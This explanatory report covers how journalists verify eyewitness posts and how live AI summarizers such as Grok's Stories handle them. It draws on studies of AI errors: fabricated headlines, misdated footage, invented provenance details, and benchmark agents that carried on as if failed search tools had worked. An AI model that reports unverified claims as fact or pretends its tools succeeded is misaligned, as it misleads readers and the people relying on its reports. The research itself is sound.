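# Verification standards for AI systems that summarize live social media

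## What do live summarizers do, and what does it mean to verify a post?

When an earthquake or a shooting happens, people nearby post what they see, and many more people post about those posts. A live summarizer is an AI system that turns recent social media posts about an unfolding event into a short account, usually a headline and a paragraph. Before such systems existed, journalists working with the same material developed a set of checks for eyewitness posts, which are posts by people who say they saw or recorded the event themselves. Journalists call these checks verification, and software can write a fluent paragraph about an event without doing any of them.

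### Four kinds of system

Summaries of trending topics are the most visible kind. X, formerly Twitter, announced one called Stories in May 2024. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, writes the text, and at launch only paying subscribers could read it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s X to Summarize News Events Using Grok AI* (2024). Human moderators wrote the summaries for a similar Twitter product, Moments, which Gulf News notes closed soon after Musk took over. Threads, Meta's competitor to X, used to show one highlighted post for each trend. Meta then began testing an AI-written description in its place and by May 2026 had expanded the summaries to Japan, Vietnam, Taiwan and Brazil, according to the trade site Social Media Today.

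A reply assistant is an AI account that answers publicly when a user tags it under a post. Grok does this on X, where it also writes Stories. Meta has been testing a similar account, @meta.ai, on Threads with users in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*. People often ask these accounts whether a particular post is true, which is closer to requesting a fact-check than a digest, and the answer appears directly under the claim.

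Chatbots with live search answer questions that users type in, usually in private. Many search the web. Grok also draws directly on X posts, a feature that the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) said in February 2025 sets it apart. Other platforms now use their own users' posts to answer questions too. Reddit has Reddit Answers, and Facebook's AI Mode draws on public posts, Groups and Reels, according to Stacked Marketer's *Facebook uses AI mode to answer user questions* (2026). The boundaries between products keep changing. For example, Hutchinson (2026), in *X's Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*, reports that Grok bots can now search posts and brand mentions for marketers.

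Alert tools serve newsrooms and emergency services. Dataminr, for example, scans public posts and other data for early signs of an event and sends its customers a short notice. An alert may be worded almost like a Stories headline, but an editor or dispatcher can call someone to check it before the public hears anything, whereas a trending summary goes straight to readers.

### What verifying a post involves

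Newsrooms began to organize this work in the 2000s. The BBC set up a desk for user-generated content in 2005, the year passengers' phone pictures showed the public the inside of the bombed London Underground. In 2010 the Irish journalist Mark Little founded Storyful, an agency that finds and verifies social media footage for news organizations. In 2014 the European Journalism Centre published the *Verification Handbook*, edited by Craig Silverman. Around the same time, researchers started Eyewitness Media Hub to study how newsrooms used pictures from the public. Eyewitness Media Hub and Storyful were among the founding members of First Draft, which trained journalists in verification from 2015. Human rights investigators needed stricter record-keeping because their material might end up in court. In 2020 the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights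 office issued the Berkeley Protocol, a standard for collecting, preserving and verifying online evidence.

First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, which Shaydanay Urbani wrote and last updated in October 2019, gives the most compact statement of the method. Urbani tells journalists to ask whether the event happened at all before they start any of the checks. If a video supposedly shows long lines at Chicago's O'Hare airport, the journalist should look for reports of trouble at the airport before studying the video. Urbani concedes that in breaking news, this may be what the journalist is trying to find out. A live summarizer is nearly always in that position. If it reads only posts, the posts that need checking are also its only evidence that the event happened.

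The guide then sets out five checks, which it calls pillars:

- Provenance is the history of a piece of content: where it first appeared, and whether this copy is the original. First Draft wants this check done first, because the uploader, date and place attached to a copy can all be wrong for the original.
- Source is the person who recorded or witnessed the thing, who may not be the person who posted it. In the guide's example somebody in Cairo films an event and sends the video to a friend in Paris, who posts it. The source is the person in Cairo.
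- Date is the moment of capture. A platform's timestamp gives only the moment of upload.
- Location is the place of capture. The location tag on a post can be wrong, or can belong to somebody who reposted the picture from another continent.
- Motivation is the reason the person recorded or shared the material, for instance whether they were an accidental witness or had come to support a cause. First Draft considers this nearly impossible to verify and keeps it anyway, since even a rough idea of the motive helps with the other four.

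The guide also uses two ideas that are not pillars themselves. The first-hand test checks whether the source was present and could have seen what they describe. The guide includes this test in its questions about the source, one of which is whether it makes sense that the account holder was near the place. Corroboration is support for a claim from a second source that does not depend on the first. Both matter more for a summarizer than for a reporter with a single video, because a summarizer handles posts from many people, most of whom were not there.

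Verification in this tradition seldom ends in a plain yes or no. First Draft's *Visual Verification Guide*, a folding card for newsrooms, gives each check a five-step scale in traffic-light colors, because full confidence in every aspect of an eyewitness picture is rare. For video, the bottom, middle and top steps are roughly:

| Check | Lowest step | Middle step | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
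| Provenance | Earlier versions turn up online | This looks like the first version online, but nobody has reached the uploader | The source sent the video directly and has spoken to the newsroom |
| Source | The video came from an anonymous address or chat number | Searches on names, profile pictures or websites identify the uploader | The source's answers fit the weather, the device and their online history |
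| Location | The picture holds too few clues | Signs, buildings and clothing point to a broad region | The source's answers fit other visual features of the area |
| Date | The sender is anonymous and there is no metadata | The upload followed soon after the event, and the images fit other eyewitness reports | Weather and shadows fit the time, date and place that the source gave |
| Motivation | Nobody knows who filmed it | The uploader has ties to an activist group, but their reason for filming is unclear | The source has explained the circumstances |

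A video can rate high on one row of the card and low on another, and the card has no formula for combining the rows into a verdict. The top step in every row for video relies on something the source told the journalist. Software that contacts nobody could reach the fourth of the five steps on provenance, location and motivation, but only the third on source and date, where the fourth step requires an exchange with the uploader or the source.

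The card also covers only photos and videos. A text post such as "they're evacuating the terminal" has no shadows or street signs to examine, so a verifier can only check who the author is, look at what else they posted, and talk to them. First Draft generally advises that a quotation from the internet is worth less than a direct interview.

### From posts to a story

Most live summarizers collect posts, group them by event, rank them, generate text, display it, and refresh it as more posts arrive. X has published enough about its products for an outsider to follow part of this process.

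Live summarizers start by collecting posts that are getting attention. X's *Trends Recommendations* lists the text of posts, details about their authors and the likelihood that a post will trend among the signals X uses to find topics. According to X's page of questions about trends, the algorithm favors topics that are popular now over those that have been popular for a while. This helps it find breaking news, but it can also help anyone who manufactures a burst of posts. In its risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, X (2025) names the coordinated, artificial amplification of trends as a known abuse. X blocks some keywords from the trends list and doesn't recommend posts that it has labelled under its policies, but a post stays eligible until X's systems flag it. These filters look for violations of X's rules, and a sincere mistake about what happened at a railway station usually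 doesn't violate them. Threads has people overseeing its trends, but according to Social Media Today, their purpose is also to avoid topics that break the community guidelines.

A provenance check would fit at this first step, to keep forty copies of one video from being counted as forty separate posts. Date and location checks fit at the next step, where software groups posts about the same event. The software will tend to group old explosion footage with a new event if its new caption uses the same words as posts about that event.

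Ranking determines which posts shape the summary. Musk said in 2024 that Grok sometimes analyzes tens of thousands of posts for one summary, so most of them can have little influence on a three-sentence paragraph. It is hard to infer from outside how Grok chooses posts. CJR recounts a test in which Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute asked the Grok-2 chatbot about the German elections. She found no pattern in the X posts it cited, which varied in popularity and came from accounts with and without blue ticks. Stories may select posts differently from the chatbot. In either product, a test for first-hand knowledge would do the most good at the ranking stage, where it would put people who were present ahead of people with many followers.

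A system has to check individual posts before it generates the summary, because a sentence merged from a hundred posts no longer has a single person to identify or a single picture to place on a map. During generation, it can still compare each draft sentence with the posts behind it and drop sentences that nobody on the scene supports. It can add labels and links when it displays the summary, and it can withdraw claims as well as add them when it refreshes the summary.

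X's developer documentation includes a sample story about a fall in the shares of Nebius, a company that rents out computing power. The story has a headline, a one-sentence "hook", a three-sentence summary, lists of the organizations and topics involved, ten posts and a disclaimer. X's *Search News* defines such a story as "An AI generated news story" and lists the fields that developers can request. None of these fields records whether anybody verified the content or how confident the system is in it.

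The sample also gives a hint about how quickly the summarizer works. X's post numbers encode the time of posting, and they show that the ten posts were made within about 25 minutes on November 14, 2025. If the story's own number follows the same scheme, the story was created about ten minutes after the last post. It was last updated three days later. Ten minutes is enough time for a reverse image search, but leaves little time for a stranger to answer a message.

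### Posts instead of articles

The most unusual thing about Stories was its source material. Musk told the newsletter Big Technology in the spring of 2024 that Grok would rely solely on posts and not look at the text of news articles. Big Technology's *Elon Musk's Plan For AI News* quotes his email as saying, "It's summarizing what people say on X." Igor Babuschkin of xAI said the aim was for Grok to understand the news "purely from what is posted on X". The newsletter suggested that this might help shield X from the copyright lawsuits that publishers were bringing against AI companies. Danielle Coffey, who heads a publishers' association, thought it "a bit too cute by half". CJR put more weight on Musk's hostility to established news outlets and his claim that X's users "are the media now".

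X still describes the product in those terms. The disclaimer on the Nebius sample calls the story "a summary of posts on X" and warns that Grok can make mistakes and that readers should verify its outputs. This is good evidence that X still presented posts as the basis of the summaries in late 2025. It is weaker evidence that Grok reads only posts, since the wording does not rule out that it now also reads the articles they link to. Article text could in any case reach Grok through posts from the start. The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos* asked what would happen when users pasted long passages of an article into their posts. The Nebius summary gives quarterly revenue, the value of a contract and analysts' average price target to the cent, which posters probably took from company statements and financial news.

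The choice makes verification harder. A reporter who writes about an attack has ideally called the police and named the witnesses. Someone who posts about the article repeats the claim, often without the attribution and sometimes after misreading it. A system that processes only the posts may then find hundreds of people agreeing on a claim that they all got from one article or one joke. Some of Grok's false headlines, such as a report that a basketball player had vandalized houses with bricks, seem to have started this way.

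### One voice in place of many

Readers of a list of posts have to judge the posts themselves, but they can use evidence such as the poster's name, the account's history, the time of posting, a picture, any hesitation the poster expresses, and replies from people who disagree. On X they may also see a Community Note, a comment that users write on a post and that X shows only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Summaries appeal to readers because they remove the need to go through all this material. When Stories launched, Social Media Today described one benefit as users no longer having to go through every post in a topic to find the key points.

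Suppose one person posts "loud bangs by the station, fireworks maybe?" and another, across town, posts that a cousin heard shots. "Shots reported near station" is a defensible summary, but it leaves out that the poster at the scene was unsure and that the one who mentioned shots was not there.

The Nebius sample shows the same thing on a small scale. Its summary distinguishes analysts, who rate the stock a strong buy, from "X users", who see the fall as a chance to buy. The hook changes these to "analysts and investors", which presents accounts of unknown standing as people with money in the market. A reader can open the ten attached posts, but no field in the sample ties a sentence to a post, and if Grok did read thousands of posts for a story, ten are a small part of what it read. To learn who is behind a given sentence, the reader has to search X for the claim and start by establishing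 its provenance.

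## How do current systems handle crowd posts, and how often are they wrong?

X's trending summaries were producing false headlines a month before the company announced them as Stories. In early April 2024, the site's Explore page carried a Grok headline that read "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", though no such strike had happened. Mashable reported that paying accounts had been posting the false claim and that Grok had written it up as news. The claim was plausible, since Israel had just bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus, and Iran did attack Israel about ten days later. But the summarizer did not establish whether the event had happened, which First Draft puts ahead of all its checks, or look for corroboration. A real barrage on a city that size would have produced videos from many streets and reports from every major news agency within minutes.

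Later that month, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game in Sacramento. Fans posted that he was "shooting bricks", which is slang for missing badly. Grok's headline was "Klay Thompson Accused in Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree", and the summary under it described houses with shattered windows. Nobody behind those posts had a broken window or had seen one, so even a crude check for first-hand sources would have ruled the posts out as evidence of vandalism.

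In December 2025 two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, was filmed wrestling a gun away from one of them. When users asked Grok about the footage, it described the video of the struggle as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, according to Gizmodo. TechCrunch reported that Grok also identified a photo of al Ahmed as an Israeli hostage, attributed other footage of the attack to a cyclone earlier that year, and credited the rescue to a man named Edward Crabtree. That name seems to have come from a barely functioning website that posed as a news outlet. Grok later corrected some of these replies. In the palm tree and cyclone replies, Grok got the origin and date of the footage wrong, and a search for earlier copies would have found none. The Crabtree story had only one source, with no independent support.

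Errors like these reach the press because they are glaring, so we can't tell from them how often such systems fail. Researchers have tried to measure the failure rate in several ways, and nearly all have studied answers to questions, mainly Grok's public replies on X.

### Fake pictures and misplaced ones

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, covers the first days of the war in June 2025. The researchers collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between June 12 and 15, and used GPT-4.1 to pick out the nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification, such as suspected fakes, recycled footage and rumors. The evidence on accuracy comes only from a handful of viral posts that users repeatedly asked Grok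 about, which makes it a good test of whether Grok answers the same question consistently.

Grok often misjudged an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, that reached more than 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted that the video was real, dared people to ask Grok, and tagged Grok himself. Grok contradicted him, but users kept tagging it under the post, 353 times in all, and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31 percent of Grok's replies accepted the video as showing damage at the Tel Aviv airport, or 34 percent counting those that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. Replies posted within the same minute contradicted each other. Some claimed the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

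This inconsistency matters more for a live summarizer than for a reply assistant. Hundreds of users each got a separate answer, and anyone who scrolled through the answers could see that they conflicted. A summarizer writes one version for everybody. If it had picked one of these answers at random, there is about a one in three chance that every reader would have read that an airport was in ruins.

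In another case, Grok identified an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings as real, citing coverage by CBS News, CNN and Newsweek of missile strikes on Tel Aviv. The coverage was accurate, but it did not establish that the video showed one of those strikes. A journalist would check the video separately, because a forger would make footage that fits the news.

Grok was also inconsistent about who was posting. It called the account Daily Iran Military the official account of Iran's military in one reply and unofficial in another. The account had a blue check mark, which any subscriber to X's premium service can have. DFRLab did find that Grok was consistent about one claim, which was posted as text with no picture. More than four million people saw the claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, and Grok answered in over 170 replies that it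 could not verify this.

The British charity Full Fact found much the same pattern the following year, across more systems. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing their article and again afterward. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One recorded error can cover as many as four models that made the same mistake.

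Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern pictures or video. In about half of those, a model accepted a fake or edited image as real. Examples include a supposed photo of the Ryanair plane window through which a passenger was nearly sucked out, and an image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire after a real arson attack in London. In about ten others, a model attached a real recording to the wrong event. Grok and ChatGPT said a recording of a fire near Glasgow Central Station showed Tel Aviv, and Grok said the same of a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia. Two Gemini models and Grok mistook a gas explosion in Russia for a large fire in Belfast. ChatGPT accepted a video game clip as footage of Israeli missile defenses. At least once, a model rejected real footage, when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged a recording of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates to be AI-generated.

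Some wrong answers included convincing detail. ChatGPT's answer about the Glasgow fire named an Israeli broadcaster, a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. It reads like the result of careful checks on source and location, and an editor in a hurry might well have accepted it.

Google and OpenAI both objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the programming interface for developers, which isn't what ordinary ChatGPT users see, and had sent links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. Google also objected to the use of the developer interface and said the Gemini models were out of date. It said that when its staff put the same claims to the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked".

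OpenAI's point about links is serious. If a model can't open the picture, it is guessing from the words around it, and Full Fact's results reveal less about its ability to analyze images. They still show that it guesses when it should report that it can't see the picture. Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when the charity's fact-checks were already online for Gemini to find. The complaint about old models is only partly right. Full Fact tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, but also Gemini 3.1 Pro, from what was then Google's latest generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in seven of the 33 entries, and Grok appears in 23.

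A bigger problem is that Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. The list shows the kinds of mistakes the models make, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

### From mistakes to rates

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, comes closest to measuring how often Grok's replies are wrong. In an early version, Grok's account on X agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5 percent of ratings for 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0 percent. That gap nearly disappears in the fifth version, from September 2026, though many people still quote it. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that in the fifth version, which used 188 posts rated by three hired professionals, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time.

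The gap shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. More than half of that change came from the humans, who agreed with each other less often on the larger set of posts. Both samples are also small. With 188 posts, a figure near 58 percent could easily be off by seven points either way. The later result is consistent with Grok being as good as a typical fact-checker or somewhat worse.

The 57.9 percent figure measures how often Grok agreed with the professionals, so the remaining 42 percent is not its error rate. The professionals disagreed with each other about 41 percent of the time. Many posts mix true and false statements, and careful people rate them differently. But matching the professionals' level of agreement doesn't make Grok right either, because it could disagree with them on different posts and for worse reasons. One comparison in the early version gives a firmer minimum for errors.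 When users asked both Grok and Perplexity's account on X about the same post, one rated it true and the other false 13.6 percent of the time, so one of them had to be wrong in those cases.

These percentages mostly concern written claims. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and sorted the answered ones by what was in dispute. Nearly 90 percent were about whether a stated fact was true, 4.6 percent about whether a quote was real, and 5 percent about whether an image or video was authentic. A system can do well on that mix, which includes many claims about politics and economics, and still fail on most war images. The newsletter Indicator, which tracks requests to Grok, says Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against trusting any one of them on fast-moving news or conflict imagery.

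The most favorable recent result comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and monitors false claims online. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, the researchers used the second type of question to ask why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to the six chatbots that Americans use most, all with web access, and to the largest search engines.

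The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the false premise at the start, analyzed it correctly, and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots met this standard on the monastery question. The chatbots also failed completely less often than the search engines did. A chatbot failed completely if its answer never challenged the story, and a search engine did if every relevant link on the results page repeated it.

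The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than both. They debunked the stories more than half the time but failed completely more often than the plain links beneath them. Google's summaries got most of the questions right, Bing's got most wrong, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google disputed the method, calling the questions rare and arguing that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. A search summary resembles a live summarizer more than a chatbot does, because it gives a short answer at the top of a page with little room for discussion. NPR's results suggest that this format may matter, but the wide spread between the three companies suggests that engineering matters at least as much.

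NPR also noticed that chatbots can put caveats late in their answers. The researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, a story that pro-Russian sites had spread with a video imitating the magazine *Le Point*. The answer attributed the story to *Le Point* itself. The caveat that Meta AI had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph, far beyond the length of a three-sentence trending summary.

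For news questions in general, the usual reference is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, and 20 percent contained invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

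The 45 percent figure includes accurate answers with misleading attributions, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The one-fifth with major accuracy problems is the better number to compare with the other studies here. The EBU also reported that the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51 to 37 percent on the questions where the BBC could compare results with its own earlier study. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still relying on the October 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for tighter AI governance at a UN side event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

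### Borrowed verification

These results look so different partly because the systems do much better after a person has done the checking and published the answer.

The timing of Grok's replies about the fake airport video shows this. DFRLab found that the Community Note was visible by 2:39 p.m. Eastern time. Grok began citing it at 2:40 and went on to use it 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, though it still treated the video as real in a few replies. The footage available to Grok was the same before and after the note appeared, but the note gave it someone else's conclusion to repeat.

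A larger example comes from the war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok mentioned it three times on the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. By the ceasefire on April 8 the total was 560, in 17 languages. Many of the mentions concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed 160 children and five staff members. Posts claimed that footage of the strike came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh's staff traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeated their findings to people who asked, including readers who would not have found them in Persian. ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so the counts don't measure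 how accurate Grok's other replies were, and the group acknowledges that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material.

Full Fact tested the same effect directly by questioning the models again after its articles appeared. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, as did every model that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election victory party. Grok cited Full Fact's article when it corrected its answer on the burning ambulances, and a Gemini model did the same when it dropped a false claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok also dropped a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor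 of New York, but then replied that he was not the mayor.

This habit of borrowing does harm when false reports are plentiful and corrections are scarce. During the 2025 war, a rumor spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, and six repeated it as fact. The accounts of Grok and Perplexity on X also confirmed it, with Perplexity citing "multiple credible reports". Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who co-wrote the study of requests to Grok, told NPR that a working paper of his found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are sparse. Researchers at Stanford tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, and found that a curated database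 of evidence was the most promising aid. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that performance on breaking news could be worse, since most of those claims were already old.

The good result from NPR came from a test of 15 stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, some of them months earlier. Chatbots with web access could look for reporting on them. That makes it a fair test of what users get when they ask about last month's propaganda, but it shows little about how chatbots perform in the first half hour after an explosion.

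Even people who ask Grok about a post usually wait longer than that. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analyzed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March 7, 2025, when X built it into the site, to May 28. It measured timing but not accuracy. The typical request to verify a post came about six hours after the post. Among posts that eventually received a helpful Community Note, the median wait for the note was 21 hours, and in 85.7 percent of cases somebody had asked Grok before the note was visible. So Grok usually answers before a note appears, but after newspapers and agencies have had time to report. A summarizer that publishes within minutes, as X's seems to have done with the Nebius story, has no note or fact-check to draw on, just as Grok had none before 2:39.

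Grok may also be drawing people away from writing Community Notes, which would leave it with fewer notes to use. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used three months of data from before Grok's arrival to project how much activity Community Notes would otherwise have had. Note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection.

### Can readers check the answer, and do they believe it?

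Readers could catch some of these errors if the answers cited their sources. Wack and Warren used a Claude model to sort Grok's replies by the evidence they offered. Only 30.4 percent gave a link or named a source, even though naming any outlet, document or institution was enough to count. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the remaining 9.8 percent gave a verdict with no evidence. So in about seven cases out of ten, a user who asked whether a post was true got no specific source to check.

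A link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim, either. In a paper from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, researchers broke Google's AI Overviews into individual factual claims and found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine. A small fraction of these were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that an overview sometimes combines several pages.

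People do seem to believe what they read. In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and his colleagues found that fact-checks by language models made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. There is no obvious reason why a confident wrong answer would be much less persuasive than a correct one.

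A single reply from Grok usually does little damage because few people besides the person who asked will see it. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. More than three-quarters of the users in their sample had called on Grok only once. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) studied over a million posts from conversations that involved Grok and found that users often treat it as a referee in heated political arguments, but that its replies drew fewer likes and replies than those of people in the same threads. A trending summary isn't limited in this way, because X displays it to people who never asked a question.

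### Summaries of a live stream

Errors are fairly simple to count in a reply, where Grok gives a verdict on a claim the user picked out. They are harder to count in a summary, which makes several claims at once, leaves others out, and changes as posts arrive. This may be why few researchers have tested summaries.

*SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It is a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, with eight tasks for AI agents that work with social media. In the task closest to live summarizing, an agent gets the name of a trending event and has to find related posts, discard the irrelevant ones, and keep updating an account of what happened, when and where. The task covers 154 events from late November 2024 to early January 2025 and draws on about 7.9 million posts.

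The researchers tested 13 models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 44.87 out of 100. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 41.04, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 36.17. The smallest Llama model scored 20.78. Gemini completed nearly 95 percent of the tasks, so technical breakdowns don't explain the leading models' low scores.

Qwen3-32B scored each agent's summary by how well it matched a reference summary of the event, so a score of 45 doesn't mean that 55 percent of the summary was false. To make the references, the researchers had GPT-4o search the web, and human reviewers then pointed out mistakes and had it try again. An agent can presumably lose points for leaving out a detail that was on the web but in none of the posts. Qwen3-32B was also one of the models tested, so its scores may be biased. Human graders who checked a sample of 800 results from three of the tasks broadly agreed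 with its scores, but found larger gaps between the models.

The benchmark also omits what makes live summarizing dangerous. The reference describes a finished event, so an agent gets no credit for writing "unconfirmed" when that was accurate. The benchmark also replaces images and videos with text captions, so an agent that receives the caption "smoke rising over an airport" cannot notice that the smoke is fake.

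In a side experiment, agents had to list the events in a given city during a given hour, but the researchers deliberately made the search tools return errors. In 13 percent of cases, DeepSeek-V3 carried on as if the tools had worked, and Kimi K2 did so in 7 percent. A live product that did this would report invented events when its feed went down.

The studies also differ in which systems they tested and what they gave them to work with:

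| Study | Period | Systems | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | June 2025 | Grok's account on X | Posts that users tagged |
| Xue and colleagues | Posts from late 2024 and early 2025 | 13 models, none newer than mid-2025 | Searchable posts, with pictures turned into text |
| Wack and Warren | January–February 2026 | Grok's account on X | Posts that users tagged |
| Full Fact | Five months from February 2026 | Grok 4, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Neutral questions with links to posts |
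| NPR | July 2026 | Six chatbots and three kinds of search summary | Typed questions about known false stories |

The companies have released newer models since the latest of these tests, and the models in SoMe are several generations old. Newer models would very likely score higher on SoMe's summary task, but they may not be any better at handling a fake video that has been online for five minutes. Full Fact has started a public benchmark to track chatbots over time. The title of its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fits the evidence on timing.

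None of these studies evaluates X's Stories or the summaries on Threads. An outside auditor could evaluate at least X's Stories, since developers can request each story along with some of the posts behind it. The auditor would have to save every version of a story as it changed and compare the first with what reporters had established a day later.

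## Can software find the original and tell whether it is genuine?

Pictures and videos in a live feed are often copies. Someone downloads a video from one platform and uploads it to another, and someone else films it playing on a screen. First Draft calls such re-uploads scrapes, and because of them it checks provenance first. A verifier who starts with the details attached to a scrape can spend half an hour confirming that the account holder lives in the right city, and then find that the video is four years old. Finding the original may also show why the picture was made. It may have started as a running joke on the message board 4chan or as part of a campaign planned in a Facebook group.

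Finding the original image doesn't establish whether it is genuine. Search and matching can expose old pictures, such as a real photograph of a 2022 flood presented as evidence of a flood today. They won't find an earlier copy of an AI image that somebody first posted this morning, because that post is the original. Signatures, watermarks and detectors are meant to help with fakes like this.

### The search by hand

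A journalist usually starts with a reverse image search, which uses a picture as the query and finds pages containing the same picture or similar ones. When First Draft compared search engines in 2019, Google let users filter results by date range but not sort them. TinEye could sort by date but had a smaller collection, and the Russian engine Yandex could also find faces and mirrored images. If an identical picture was online before the event, it can't show the event, and the journalist can stop searching.

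For a video, the journalist searches for individual frames. The first frame is a good place to start, because platforms often use it as the thumbnail. The InVID browser plugin extracts a set of frames and lets the user search for any of them with one click. It also picks out comments that may help, such as a viewer's remark that the clip is old.

The next step is to search each platform by date for the earliest upload and compare the copies. A longer, sharper or less cropped copy is usually closer to the original, and it can also show that a suspected fake is real. In July 2026, people claimed that the newspaper in a "proof of life" photo of US Senator Mitch McConnell had garbled text, a common flaw in AI images. Thompson (2026) rejected the claim in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, and asked the senator's office for the photo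 at the resolution it had sent to the press.

Finally, the journalist asks the uploader for the original file. Digital cameras store Exif data in each picture: the date and time, the device, the camera settings and, if GPS was on, the coordinates. Almost all platforms remove this data on upload. *Finding and Recording Metadata*, a guide from WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, treats the data in an original file as a starting point that nobody should trust implicitly. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes unsigned metadata as easy to edit, so First Draft's 2019 view that only the most sophisticated fraudsters would try to alter the data now looks too confident.

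First Draft's grading card for photos is outdated in a similar way. A photo earns the second-highest grade for provenance if nobody can find another version online and basic checks of shadows and reflections reveal nothing odd. A good AI image made five minutes ago can pass both tests, and software that followed the card would then give it that grade.

### Matching copies automatically

Software can do most of this work without a journalist. It can pull frames from a video at regular intervals, search for each one, sort the matches by date, keep the sharpest copy and read any metadata that survives. Only the request for the original file requires a stranger to reply.

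A chatbot may say where a picture comes from without taking any of these steps. On June 9, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom posted photos of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* had published the same day. Yet Tuquero (2025) reports in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* that ChatGPT and Grok claimed the photos came from the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. A live summarizer should base its answer about a picture's origin on a search that returns a dated page an editor or reader can open.

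To find copies among millions of uploads, software needs a quick way to compare pictures. An ordinary hash function turns a file into a short code, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so it finds only exact duplicates. A perceptual hash gives near-identical pictures near-identical codes. Young and colleagues group perceptual hashing methods into those that divide a picture into squares, those that transform it into waves, and those that use machine learning.

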